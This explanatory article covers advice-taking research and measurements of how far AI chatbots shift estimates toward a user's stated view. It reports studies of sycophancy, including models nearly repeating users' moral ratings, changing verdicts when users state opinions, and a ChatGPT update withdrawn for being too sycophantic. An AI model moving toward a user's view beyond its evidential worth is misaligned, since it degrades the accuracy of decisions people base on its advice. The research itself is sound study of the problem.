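# How people use advice from AI systems that shift toward the user's own estimate

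## How do psychologists measure the use of advice, and what have they found?

Psychologists who study advice-taking examine how people revise a judgment after hearing someone else's. For example, a patient may have a rough idea of how risky an operation is and then hear the surgeon's figure. Psychologists call the person who makes the final decision the "judge". The "adviser" is the person or system that supplies an estimate, an answer or arguments. Since the mid-1990s, they have studied judges and advisers with the same simple laboratory experiment, mostly using human advisers who formed their opinions alone.

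People who ask a chatbot for an estimate may mention their own first, and the chatbot's answer may shift toward it. An adviser whose advice depends on what the judge has said is called an adaptive adviser. This dependence can be reasonable, since the judge may know something useful. It can also be sycophancy, which means moving toward the user's view, or praising it, more than its value as evidence justifies. The effects of this shift are easiest to see by comparison with the ordinary case, in which the adviser doesn't know what the judge thinks.

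### The judge-adviser experiment

The judge gives an initial estimate alone, sees the adviser's estimate, and then gives a final estimate. The judge is free to keep the first answer, adopt the adviser's or settle somewhere between them. Researchers trace the design to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) used it to measure how much weight people put on advice and, in one study, how much they would pay for it.

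In a typical version, from *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), thirty students in Jerusalem estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then went through the questions again, saw their first answer next to that of an adviser, an anonymous student from an earlier study, and gave a final answer. They never saw the correct answers, but they earned a bonus of one shekel (about $0.30) for every final estimate with a smaller than average error, which gave them a reason to use the advice well.

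The standard measure of what the judge did with the advice is the weight of advice, w:

w = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, an adviser says 1830, and the judge settles on 1885. The judge has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, so w = 20/75, or about 0.27. A judge who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and one who fully adopts it has a weight of 1. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, which is a minor problem in ordinary experiments but a major one when the adviser adapts.

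### How far people move

The average weight among Yaniv's students was also 0.27. Twenty-eight of the thirty averaged less than 0.5, the weight that would suit two equally good opinions. The advisers came from the same student population as the judges and were, if anything, slightly more accurate, with an average error of about 50 years, against 56 for the judges' initial estimates. Psychologists call this tendency to underweight advice egocentric discounting. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that judges typically move 20 to 30% of the way toward the advice.

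That range fits the classic experiments better than it fits the literature as a whole. Across 129 datasets with some 17,000 participants, the average weight is about 0.39, although signs of publication bias suggest that the true figure is lower. The weight depends a good deal on what judges believe about the adviser. It averages about 0.48 when experimenters present the adviser as good, for instance as an expert, and about 0.32 when they present the adviser as poor. Among adults, judges' age, gender and culture make no detectable difference.

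An average can also misrepresent what individuals do. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and separated three responses: declining the advice, adopting it fully, and compromising. Compromise was the most common overall, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. Full adoption was fairly rare. A mean weight of 0.3 could therefore come from people who each move 30% of the way towards the advice, or from many who do not move at all and a minority who move a long way.

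The weight judges give to advice also depends on how far it is from their own estimate. In a second study, Yaniv varied whether the advice was near the judge's initial estimate, at a middle distance or far away. Judges who knew the subject well gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice 0.17, while less knowledgeable judges showed no clear pattern. An adviser's reputation also develops over repeated encounters. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that judges form it quickly but revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

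### Why people hold back

According to Yaniv, judges discount advice because they can recall the evidence behind their own answer but have no access to the evidence behind the adviser's. The data fit this explanation fairly well. In the first study, the more accurate half of the judges, who presumably had more evidence to recall, gave advice a weight of 0.20, while the less accurate half gave it a weight of 0.33.

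Trouche and colleagues tested whether people favour their own opinion because they remember the reasons for it. Ninety-nine Americans estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers beside one presented as another participant's. On one question, the experimenters labelled the participant's real answer as the other person's and an arbitrary number as the participant's own. About three quarters of the participants reported noticing nothing. If remembered reasons explained the preference, these participants should have moved strongly toward the "advice", because it was the answer they had reasons for. Instead, they favoured the number labelled as their own. They might have invented reasons for that number, but in a further experiment, time pressure did not weaken the effect, even though it leaves less time to invent reasons.

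There is also evidence against two other explanations for why people discount advice. One is anchoring, in which a first number pulls later judgments toward it. Trouche and colleagues point out that anchoring usually fades quickly, yet judges still discount advice when they do several other tasks between their first and final estimates. The other is conceit. Judges do overrate themselves compared with their advisers, but the discounting remains after researchers correct for this statistically. Trouche and colleagues propose that people distrust communicated information by default because other people's interests seldom match their own, and that they become less distrustful when they see expertise or hear a good argument. This proposal explains what discounting is for, but not which mental process produces it. Their experiments support it mainly by providing evidence against the other explanations.

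### Why two estimates are better than one

Discounting advice usually makes estimates less accurate because the advice is usually useful, as the Suez example shows. The canal opened in 1869. The judge's first estimate, 1905, was 36 years too late, and the adviser's, 1830, was 39 years too early, so their midpoint, 1867.5, is off by only a year and a half. The judge moved only to 1885, which is still 16 years too late.

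Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this situation bracketing. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, so averaging them cancels part of the error. If the adviser had said 1940, both people would have erred in the same direction. The average of 1905 and 1940 misses by 53.5 years, which is the mean of the two separate errors (36 and 71). Averaging therefore does no worse than picking one of the two people at random, and it does better whenever their estimates bracket the truth. But participants in Larrick and Soll's experiments commonly thought that averaging two people's answers was, on the whole, no better than relying on one of them, and someone who believes that has little reason to compromise.

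Over many questions the benefit follows from a short calculation. Let the judge's initial error be e₁ and the adviser's e₂. A judge who gives the advice weight w ends with the error

(1 − w)e₁ + we₂

Suppose that judge and adviser are equally accurate, that neither errs systematically high or low, and that their errors are independent, so that knowing one error reveals nothing about the other. If σ² is the mean squared error of either person alone, the mean squared error of the final estimate is

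[(1 − w)² + w²]σ²

At w = 0 this is σ². At w = 0.5 it reaches its minimum, half of σ², and the average is more accurate in the long run than either person. At w = 0.27 it is about 0.61σ², so a judge who moves only about a quarter of the way toward the advice gets almost four fifths of the available improvement.

In ordinary units of error, the same calculation predicts a fall of about 22% at w = 0.27. The students in Yaniv's first study cut their mean error from 56.2 to 44.8 years, or 20%. The match is this close partly by luck, since individual weights varied widely and people who answer the same question tend to share some misconceptions. But hearing a second opinion at all seems to matter more than weighting it exactly right. Yaniv calculated that if every judge had given the advice 0.17 more weight, the further gain would have been only 3 to 6%, too small to distinguish from chance.

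Independence matters far more than the exact weight. If the judge's and adviser's errors have a correlation of ρ, the mean squared error of the simple average is (1 + ρ)/2 times σ². Averaging therefore removes half of the mean squared error when ρ = 0, a tenth when ρ = 0.8, and none when ρ = 1, when the adviser makes exactly the judge's mistakes. Adding more advisers does not solve the problem. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, often very few. If all the sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them is no more informative than two independent sources.

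Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, measured how much it matters whether a second estimate comes from another person. They asked 101 students in Basel to date forty historical events twice. The second time, one group simply made another estimate. The other group had to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and answer again. The researchers then averaged each person's first estimate with second estimates from three different sources.

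| Source of the second estimate | How often the two estimates bracketed the truth | Reduction in error from averaging (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, asked again | 7.9% | 0.3 |
| The same person, told to assume the first answer was wrong | 13.6% | 4.1 |
| Another participant | 17.6% | 7.1 |

Asking the same person twice was nearly worthless, because the second answer drew on the same knowledge and repeated the same mistakes.

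Advice can also improve the initial estimates that judges give on later questions, before they have seen any advice on them. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, found this improvement in three experiments, particularly when the earlier advice had been good. For instance, a judge who keeps overestimating distances can notice that the advice is always lower and adjust.

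### Confidence, calibration and the Brier score

Many experiments also record confidence, because a judge can make an accurate estimate and still be far too sure of it, or not sure enough. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, a well-calibrated judge is correct on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, combines confidence and correctness in a single number. For each answer, take the stated probability p that it is right and subtract the outcome o, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Square the difference, then average over all the answers:

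Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose a judge answers ten yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence each and gets eight right. The judge is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. With only six right, the score would be 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 for stating 50% confidence on every question. Calibration is only part of the score. Another judge also gets eight right, but claims 100% confidence on five questions, all of them correct, and 60% on the other five, of which three are correct. This judge is just as well calibrated but has a better score, 0.12, because they were more confident on the questions they were more likely to get right.

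Judges also pay attention to an adviser's calibration. In an experiment reported in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019), 46 volunteers decided which of two briefly flashed boxes held more dots and then heard one of four recorded advisers, who said either "I'm sure" or "I think". Half the volunteers learned after each decision whether they had been right. Both halves came to value the accurate advisers and the calibrated ones. These advisers made their judgments independently of the volunteers. Judges are less discerning about whether opinions are independent. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) argues that people draw some confidence even from a consensus among opinions that are not independent.

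### Advice from algorithms

In experiments with numerical estimates and forecasts, people often moved further toward advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Older work had led researchers to expect that people would distrust a computer's estimate even when it was better than a human's.

Recent meta-analyses suggest that people's willingness to use AI depends largely on the task. One covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Jackson Lu, a co-author, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people favour AI only when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales and dating a painting as examples that meet both conditions. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth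 of a standard deviation. They say consumers' resistance depends on context and is changing rapidly.

Much of this evidence concerns preferences, but stated preferences are a poor guide to w. People who say they would rather hear from a human may still follow a machine's estimate after seeing it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that for this reason separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. The meta-analysis reports a strong "human superiority effect". The weight people give AI advice varies across tasks, and figures from before chatbots became common may already be out of date.

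### Advice that ignores the judge's answer

Nearly all of these experiments assume that the adviser's number does not depend on the judge's. In Yaniv's first study, the computer drew each piece of advice at random from fifty answers that other students had given. Trouche and colleagues fixed the advice on their ordinary questions in advance, using the correct figures. Schultze and colleagues state the condition in their summary of the field, where they say that taking advice increases accuracy when the adviser gives an independent and well-meant opinion.

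Yaniv's second and third studies were exceptions, because they needed advice at set distances from the judge's initial estimate. In the second, the computer picked a suitable answer from a pool of 120 real ones, and judges' errors still fell by about 20%. In the third, the computer generated the advice by moving the judge's initial estimate up or down by 15 to 75 years, so that half of the advice pointed toward the truth and half away from it. The 76 judges in that study did not realize the advice was made this way. They gave it about as much weight as judges usually give to a real person's opinion, between 0.23 and 0.38 depending on how far it was from their estimate and how much they knew. Their average error fell from 65.6 years to 63.4, a change that could have been due to chance.

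## Do AI advisers move toward the estimate a user has stated, and how far?

Many AI advisers move toward the estimate a user has stated, but how far they move varies widely. Some language models (the systems behind chatbots) give the answer they would have given anyway, while others repeat the user's number almost exactly. To measure the shift, researchers need to know what the adviser would have answered without hearing from the user, which ordinary judge-adviser experiments never required.

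### The blind estimate and the adaptation weight

That answer is the adviser's blind estimate. The adaptation weight, written λ (lambda), is the share of the distance from the blind estimate to the judge's estimate that the adviser covers:

λ = (advice − blind estimate) / (judge's estimate − blind estimate)

Suppose the judge who guessed that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 asks a chatbot for the date. It answers 1830 if the judge gives no estimate, but 1860 if the judge adds "I think it was 1905". The chatbot has moved 30 of the 75 years toward the judge's estimate, so λ = 30/75 = 0.4. λ is 0 if the adviser ignores the judge's estimate, 1 if it repeats the estimate, and negative if it moves away from it. The calculation is the same as for the weight of advice, but λ measures the weight that the adviser gives the judge's estimate.

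To get both of the adviser's numbers, researchers have to ask the question in two separate conversations, once without the user's estimate and once with it. Because language models also vary their answers at random, researchers have to repeat each version many times and average the results. Even then, the ratio becomes erratic when the user's estimate is close to the adviser's blind estimate, and it is undefined when the two are equal.

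The first conversation must also be free of other clues to the user's view. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with AI-driven personas who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots converged toward the persona's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90% of conversations. That figure doesn't show how far they moved, but it suggests that a chatbot may start responding to a user's views well before the user mentions an estimate.

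### Three reasons for the same movement

Three processes could move a chatbot's estimate from 1830 to 1860, and all three would give the same λ. In anchoring, any number in the prompt pulls the estimate toward it, even an irrelevant one. In sycophancy, the estimate moves because the number is the user's. In inference, an unsure chatbot has reason to treat the user's date as evidence, because the user may have read it somewhere.

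Researchers can distinguish anchoring, use of the number as evidence, and sycophancy by changing where the number comes from. If 1905 came up on a slot machine, it is neither evidence nor anyone's opinion, so any movement toward it is anchoring. If a stranger suggested 1905, the model may also be using it as evidence. If the user suggested it, all three causes can operate, and the extra movement compared with the stranger's case is a rough measure of sycophancy. The measure is rough because a user may know more than a stranger, just as a homeowner's guess at the value of their house deserves more weight than a passer-by's.

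### Anchoring on numbers that belong to nobody

The largest of the earlier tests comes from Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. They used a classic procedure from psychology. The model first had to say whether, for example, the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then had to estimate the number. The researchers repeated each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and calculated an anchoring index:

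anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

This index is closely related to λ. Suppose a model has a blind estimate b and moves a share λ of the way toward any anchor it sees. It answers b + λ(H − b) after a high anchor H and b + λ(L − b) after a low anchor L. The difference between these answers is λ(H − L), and dividing by H − L gives λ. The index is therefore an adaptation weight for numbers that do not come from the user, and researchers can calculate it without measuring the blind estimate.

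Across eleven models from 2024 and 2025, the average index ran from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, to 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Huang and colleagues put the usual figure for people at 0.4 to 0.6. They discarded minus signs before averaging, so random variation could only raise their figures. In a second test, they put an irrelevant sentence before the question, such as one giving the number on which a slot machine had stopped. Answers changed by an average of 8% in the least affected model and 62% in the most affected.

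Some small models remain easy to anchor. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine possible numbers. They compared prompts that began with a slot-machine number against identical prompts with a string of Xs in its place. In four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the irrelevant number moved the expected answer by about 2 to 20% of the range of the answer choices. Earlier work they describe found that models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong and moved toward them when they were right but unsure, which suggests that confidence matters more than knowledge here.

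Newer and larger models move less toward an anchor. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models fifty factual questions, with anchors set at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the anchors to a random number generator. The average index, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It was 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, so its answers were about 3% higher after the high anchor than after the low one. It was 0.946 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which came close to copying the random number and gave answers more than twice as high after the high anchor as after the low one.

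These results may make the best models look less prone to anchoring than they are, because models don't have to rely on an anchor for questions they can already answer. In a preliminary check, GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer too many of the questions for Jhang to run the planned significance tests on it. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered the index to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B but raised it to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b.

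Jhang also tested how the models respond to informed advice, which is closer to real evidence than a random number. The models read that an independent adviser had reviewed a person's circumstances and recommended one of two options for an everyday decision, then judged which option was better for that person. Switching the recommendation from one option to the other changed every model's probability by more than 5 percentage points. So even the models that nearly ignored random numbers responded to informed opinions, as a good adviser should. But none of these tests measured sycophancy, because the opinion was never the user's own.

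### BASIL: comparing the user with a stranger

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, designed a method to isolate the user's effect. The name stands for Bayesian Assessment of Sycophancy in LLMs. The model estimates the probability of some outcome X after reading a piece of evidence E. For example, X might be that a negotiation ends in a deal, and E that one side is running out of time. The researchers put the question in three ways:

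- With no opinion, the prompt contains only the situation and the evidence.
- With a third party's opinion, it adds that a named person believes X will happen. The name is a common first name, chosen at random.
- With the user's opinion, "I" replaces the name.

The difference between the model's answers to the first and second prompts shows how much it moves because someone holds the opinion. The difference between its answers to the second and third shows how much further it moves because that person is the user. Most earlier tests compared only the first and third, so they could not separate the two effects.

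The researchers measure each shift in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because moving from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change of mind than moving from 50% to 54%. On this scale, a shift of 0.4 raises an estimate from 50% to about 60%.

The study used three tasks with uncertain answers: forecasting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether an action is acceptable in a particular culture. In the third task, the evidence was the country where the action happened. In the other two, a GPT-5 model wrote the evidence, and human annotators rated samples of it, judging 77% to be high quality for the conversations and 92% for the moral stories. The table gives the results for six models when each stated its probability once.

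| Model | Shift from no opinion to a stranger's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's | Total shift | Where the total would take an estimate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 60% |
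| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 54% |

The two parts do not add up exactly to the total in every row. Still, every model moved further toward the user's opinion than toward a stranger's, and all six differences were statistically significant. The split between the two parts varied widely across models. GPT-4o mini moved almost as far toward a stranger's opinion as toward the user's, so a test without the stranger would have overstated the effect of the opinion being the user's about fivefold. The two Llama models moved a long way toward the user's opinion, but either did not move toward the stranger's or moved slightly away from it.

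The direction of the shift is better established than its size. When Atwell and colleagues asked each question five times and allowed the answers to vary, the total shift for Llama 3.2 1B fell from 1.16 to 0.51. In a small trial with Llama 3.2 3B, changing "I think" to "I'm pretty sure" in the prompt also more than doubled the total shift. That increase could be sycophancy or a sensible response to a more confident source.

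The stranger is also an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues point out that a user who mentions only one side's opinion may seem to lean that way. If so, the second prompt already produces some sycophancy, and the further shift understates the total. A real user could also know something a stranger doesn't, which would make the shift partly reasonable, but in these prompts neither the stranger nor the user gave reasons or credentials.

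The second half of the method asks whether the opinion makes the model's reasoning worse, without requiring a correct answer. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a consistent reasoner should assign to X after learning E. The researchers asked each model for three ingredients: P(X), the probability of X before the evidence; P(E|X), the probability of seeing the evidence if X is true; and P(E|not X), its probability if X is false. The model's own numbers then imply what it should conclude:

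P*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)(1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model puts the chance of a deal at 40%, and the chance of seeing a certain piece of evidence at 60% if there will be a deal and 30% if there won't. If that evidence appears, the model should raise its estimate to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or about 57%. If it raises the estimate to 65%, it has over-updated by 8 points, and a user's opinion that pushes the estimate to 75% increases the error to 18 points. If it raises the estimate only to 45%, it has under-updated by 12 points, and a user's opinion that pushes the estimate to 55% reduces the error to 2 points.

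Overall, the user's opinion changed the typical error only slightly, by −3 to +6 percentage points depending on the model. The error rose by 3 to 21 points in cases where the model had over-updated and then moved toward the user, and fell by 9 to 36 points in cases where it had under-updated. Atwell and colleagues describe this improvement as being right for the wrong reason.

Part of this finding follows from arithmetic, because an estimate that is already too high must become less accurate if it rises. The informative result is how large the changes were. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models were far from consistent. Their typical error ranged from about 20 points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B, more than the opinion usually added. The benchmark P* also accounts for E but not for the opinion, so a model that treated the user's belief as weak evidence would be counted as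 in error even if it weighed that belief correctly.

BASIL separates the user's effect from the effect of any opinion better than other available work, but it does not measure λ, because the user in its prompts believes that X will happen and never says how strongly. People who say they believe something rarely mean that they are certain, so we can't treat the belief as 100% and count a move from 50% to 60% as a λ of 0.2. The method could be adapted by having both the stranger and the user state a probability. Atwell and colleagues also used their consistency measure to train a small model to move less.

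### Movement toward a user's rating

The closest published measurements of λ come from moral judgments. In *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026) asked three versions of GPT-5.4 to rate the behaviour in 25 ambiguous scenarios from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable). In one scenario, a financial analyst uses unapproved software for a budget report because he thinks it reduces mistakes. The models rated each scenario 33 times with no opinion in the prompt, which gives a blind estimate, and 33 times with each of four prompts that included the user's rating.

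When the user rated the behaviour −5, the published averages imply that the full-size model had a λ of between about 0.1 and 0.8, depending on the kind of scenario. In scenarios about fairness, its average rating went from −3.43 to −4.65, more than three quarters of the distance to −5. In scenarios about authority, it went from 1.52 to 0.90, less than a tenth of the distance. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini mostly had a λ of 0.7 to 0.8. Nano, the smallest, had a λ of 0.9 to 1.0, so it practically repeated the user's rating.

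The prompts with a rating of −5 also included a claim that there was a clear consensus, which a model might reasonably count as evidence. The milder prompts, with a rating of −2, did not include this claim, and the full-size model still moved about two thirds of the distance in the fairness scenarios and a third in the authority scenarios, so the claim cannot explain all of the movement. But Zhou and colleagues did not include a stranger's rating or a random number, so their figures combine all three causes. Each figure is also based on only five scenarios.

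How far the models moved depended on whether the user's estimate was harsh or generous. When the user rated the behaviour +5 and claimed a consensus in its favour, Mini and Nano hardly moved, and in several cases moved slightly the other way. A single λ therefore can't describe a model across all questions and users, and an average would hide that the same model can repeat a harsh verdict and ignore a generous one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may make cautious answers easier to produce than permissive ones, but they did not test this.

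### When the only measure is whether the answer changed

For most current models, published measures of movement toward the user record only whether the answer changed, so they cannot be converted into λ. If a user is sure that a claim is false, a model that lowers its probability for the claim from 51% to 49% has changed its answer with a λ of only 0.04, while one that goes from 95% to 55% has kept its answer with a λ of 0.42.

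*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test of this kind, with about 760,000 trials on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the main part, a model gave its verdict on one of 240 short moral stories, the user replied, and the model answered again. Because models sometimes change their answer for no reason, the researchers also ran a matched control that was identical except that it left out the user's reply. They counted only the changes beyond those seen in the control.

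A fairly confident statement of the opposite opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 38.1 percentage points in GPT-5 mini and 25.5 in Claude Sonnet 5, but had no effect on the rate in Claude Opus 5. The effect depended heavily on the model's own uncertainty. Sonnet 5's increase was 91.7 points on the ten stories where it was close to evenly split, compared with 17.5 on the stories where it had given the same verdict every time. People tend to ask for advice when a question is hard, so an average over mostly easy cases may understate the effect they encounter.

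Across the models, how much a user's stated opinion swayed the answers was almost unrelated to how much a challenge did. When the user disputed the verdict without offering another, GPT-5 mini and Sonnet 5 changed their answers 4 to 5 percentage points more often than in the control, compared with 21.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15.2 points for Sonnet 4.6.

Developers' general statements about sycophancy don't show how far a model's estimate would move toward a user's. Measuring that requires asking the same numerical question with and without the user's estimate. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Huang and Zhang also found Sonnet 5 much steadier than Sonnet 4.6 when users challenged it, but much less steady when users stated an opinion, as they do when they mention an estimate.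 With a stated opinion, the increase was 25.5 points for Sonnet 5 and 2.9 for Sonnet 4.6. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy, but such comparisons over time also don't show how far an estimate would move.

A changed answer can be better or worse than the original. In arithmetic tests, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem after a challenge and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) therefore records results separately for cases where the user's opinion is right and cases where it is wrong.

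The details of the prompt can also produce changes that look like deference. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) had four older models decide whether the user or a friend had won a bet. All four favoured whichever answer came last in the prompt, and they agreed with the user more when the user's answer was last. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mistral Large, were sycophantic in ordinary questions but tended to side against the user when agreeing would have meant that the friend lost the bet. According to research reviewed in *SWAY* (2026), sycophancy is also substantially higher when users make statements than when they ask questions, and higher still when they write in the first person, as in "I think it was 1905".

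### Why training on approval can produce agreement

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to score well with that second model. If people tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, the chatbot receives higher scores for agreeing, even if nobody intends this. A rater who is convinced that the canal opened in 1905 will probably find 1890 more plausible than 1869, and the training process cannot detect the error. Zhou and colleagues point to work from 2023 suggesting that both human raters and the models trained on their choices sometimes rate agreement above an accurate correction.

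In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after it proved too sycophantic. In passages quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI says that its automated tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company also reports that ChatGPT's stored memories of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

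Training on approval probably doesn't fully explain sycophancy, because sycophancy also varies with model size, and not in a consistent direction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites early tests in which larger models were more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer. Within the GPT-5.4 family, however, the smallest model came closest to repeating the user's harshest ratings.

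## What does the adviser's movement do to the accuracy of the final estimate?

When an adviser moves toward the judge's estimate, the judge's final estimate ends up closer to their initial one. This usually makes the final estimate less accurate, because most people already give good advice too little weight. It improves accuracy only when the judge would otherwise have given the advice too much weight. Both effects follow from a short calculation. Experiments with human advisers have found a similar loss of accuracy when people mention their own estimate while asking for advice.

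### One round of advice

Suppose a judge estimates a quantity at 80 and the true value is 110. The adviser's blind estimate is 120, and the judge's weight of advice is 0.3. If the adviser gives its blind estimate, the judge moves 30% of the way from 80 to 120 and finishes at 92. If the adviser has seen the judge's 80 and has an adaptation weight of 0.6, it moves 60% of the way from 120 to 80 and answers 96. The judge then moves 30% of the way from 80 to 96 and finishes at 84.8. The judge's initial error of 30 falls to 18 with the blind estimate, but only to 25.2 with the adapted advice.

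The general result takes two steps. The adviser mixes its blind estimate with the judge's initial estimate:

advice = (1 − λ) × blind estimate + λ × initial estimate

The judge then moves a share w of the way toward the advice:

final estimate = initial estimate + w × (advice − initial estimate)

Putting the first line into the second gives

final estimate = initial estimate + w(1 − λ) × (blind estimate − initial estimate)

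The net influence, k = w(1 − λ), is the share of the distance to the blind estimate that the judge moves. In the example, k is 0.3 when the adviser ignores the judge's number and 0.12 when it adapts.

Because only the product matters, a judge who gives unmoved advice a weight of 0.12 reaches the same final estimate as one who gives this adapted advice a weight of 0.3. A judge could make up for the adviser's movement by trusting the adviser much more, but w would have to be 0.75 to reach 92 with the adapted advice. If λ were above 0.7, even a judge who adopted the advice completely would fall short of 92.

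A judge who knew λ could also calculate the adviser's blind estimate. If the judge's own estimate is 80, the advice is 96 and λ is 0.6, the blind estimate must be (96 − 0.6 × 80)/0.4 = 120, so the judge would lose no information from the movement. But someone using a chatbot sees only the advice and doesn't know λ, which varies with the model, the question and the wording. If λ is 1, the advice repeats the judge's estimate, and the blind estimate can't be calculated from it.

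### More accurate advice, less accurate result

Movement can make the advice more accurate but the judge's final estimate less accurate. In the example, an adviser with a λ of 0.25 answers 110, which is exactly right, and the judge finishes at 89. Without movement, the adviser answers 120, which is wrong by 10, but the judge finishes at 92, which is closer to the truth.

This happens because the judge's 80 counts twice. The adviser mixes it into the advice, and the judge, not knowing this, mixes it in again. A test that scored only the chatbot's answers would count the movement as an improvement, even though the person using those answers ends up with a less accurate final estimate.

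### The error over many questions

A single example depends on the numbers chosen, so it helps to average over many questions. The calculation for ordinary advice carries over, with k in place of w. If e_J is the error of the judge's initial estimate and e_A that of the adviser's blind estimate, the final error is (1 − k)e_J + ke_A. Squaring this and averaging gives

mean squared error = (1 − k)²σ_J² + k²σ_A² + 2k(1 − k)ρσ_Jσ_A

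Here σ_J is the typical error of the judge's initial estimates, σ_A is that of the adviser's blind estimates, and ρ is again the correlation between the two errors. "Typical error" means the square root of the mean squared error, so large misses count for more than small ones. The first term is what remains of the judge's own error, the second is the error taken on from the adviser, and the last is the part that doesn't cancel when the two tend to be wrong in the same direction.

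The formula assumes that w and λ stay the same from question to question and that neither party errs systematically high or low.

The net influence that minimizes the error is

best k = (σ_J² − ρσ_Jσ_A) / (σ_J² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Jσ_A)

When ρ is 0, this reduces to σ_J²/(σ_J² + σ_A²), so the adviser's estimate should get more weight the less accurate the judge is. Forecasters use the same reasoning to combine predictions. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of that field, traces this reasoning to Bates and Granger's 1969 work on pairs of forecasts.

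The table applies the formula to three pairs of judge and adviser whose errors are unrelated. The judge's own typical error is always 10.

| Case | Adviser's blind error | w | Final error, λ = 0 | Final error, λ = 0.5 | Best possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill | 10 | 0.3 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 7.1 (k = 0.5) |
| Better adviser | 5 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 4.5 (k = 0.8) |
| Poor adviser, over-trusting judge | 20 | 0.8 | 16.1 | 10.0 | 8.9 (k = 0.2) |

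When the judge and adviser are equally skilled, the judge's reluctance to use advice adds only half a point to the best possible error, but the adviser's movement adds another full point. Error changes slowly near the best k and faster further away, so a judge who already underuses advice loses the most accuracy when the adviser moves toward the judge's estimate. The advice itself improves, as in the running example. Its typical error falls from 10 to 7.1, because an adviser that moves halfway has averaged the two estimates. A judge who adopted that advice outright would have the best possible error, but one who moves only 30% of the way toward it has an error of 8.6.

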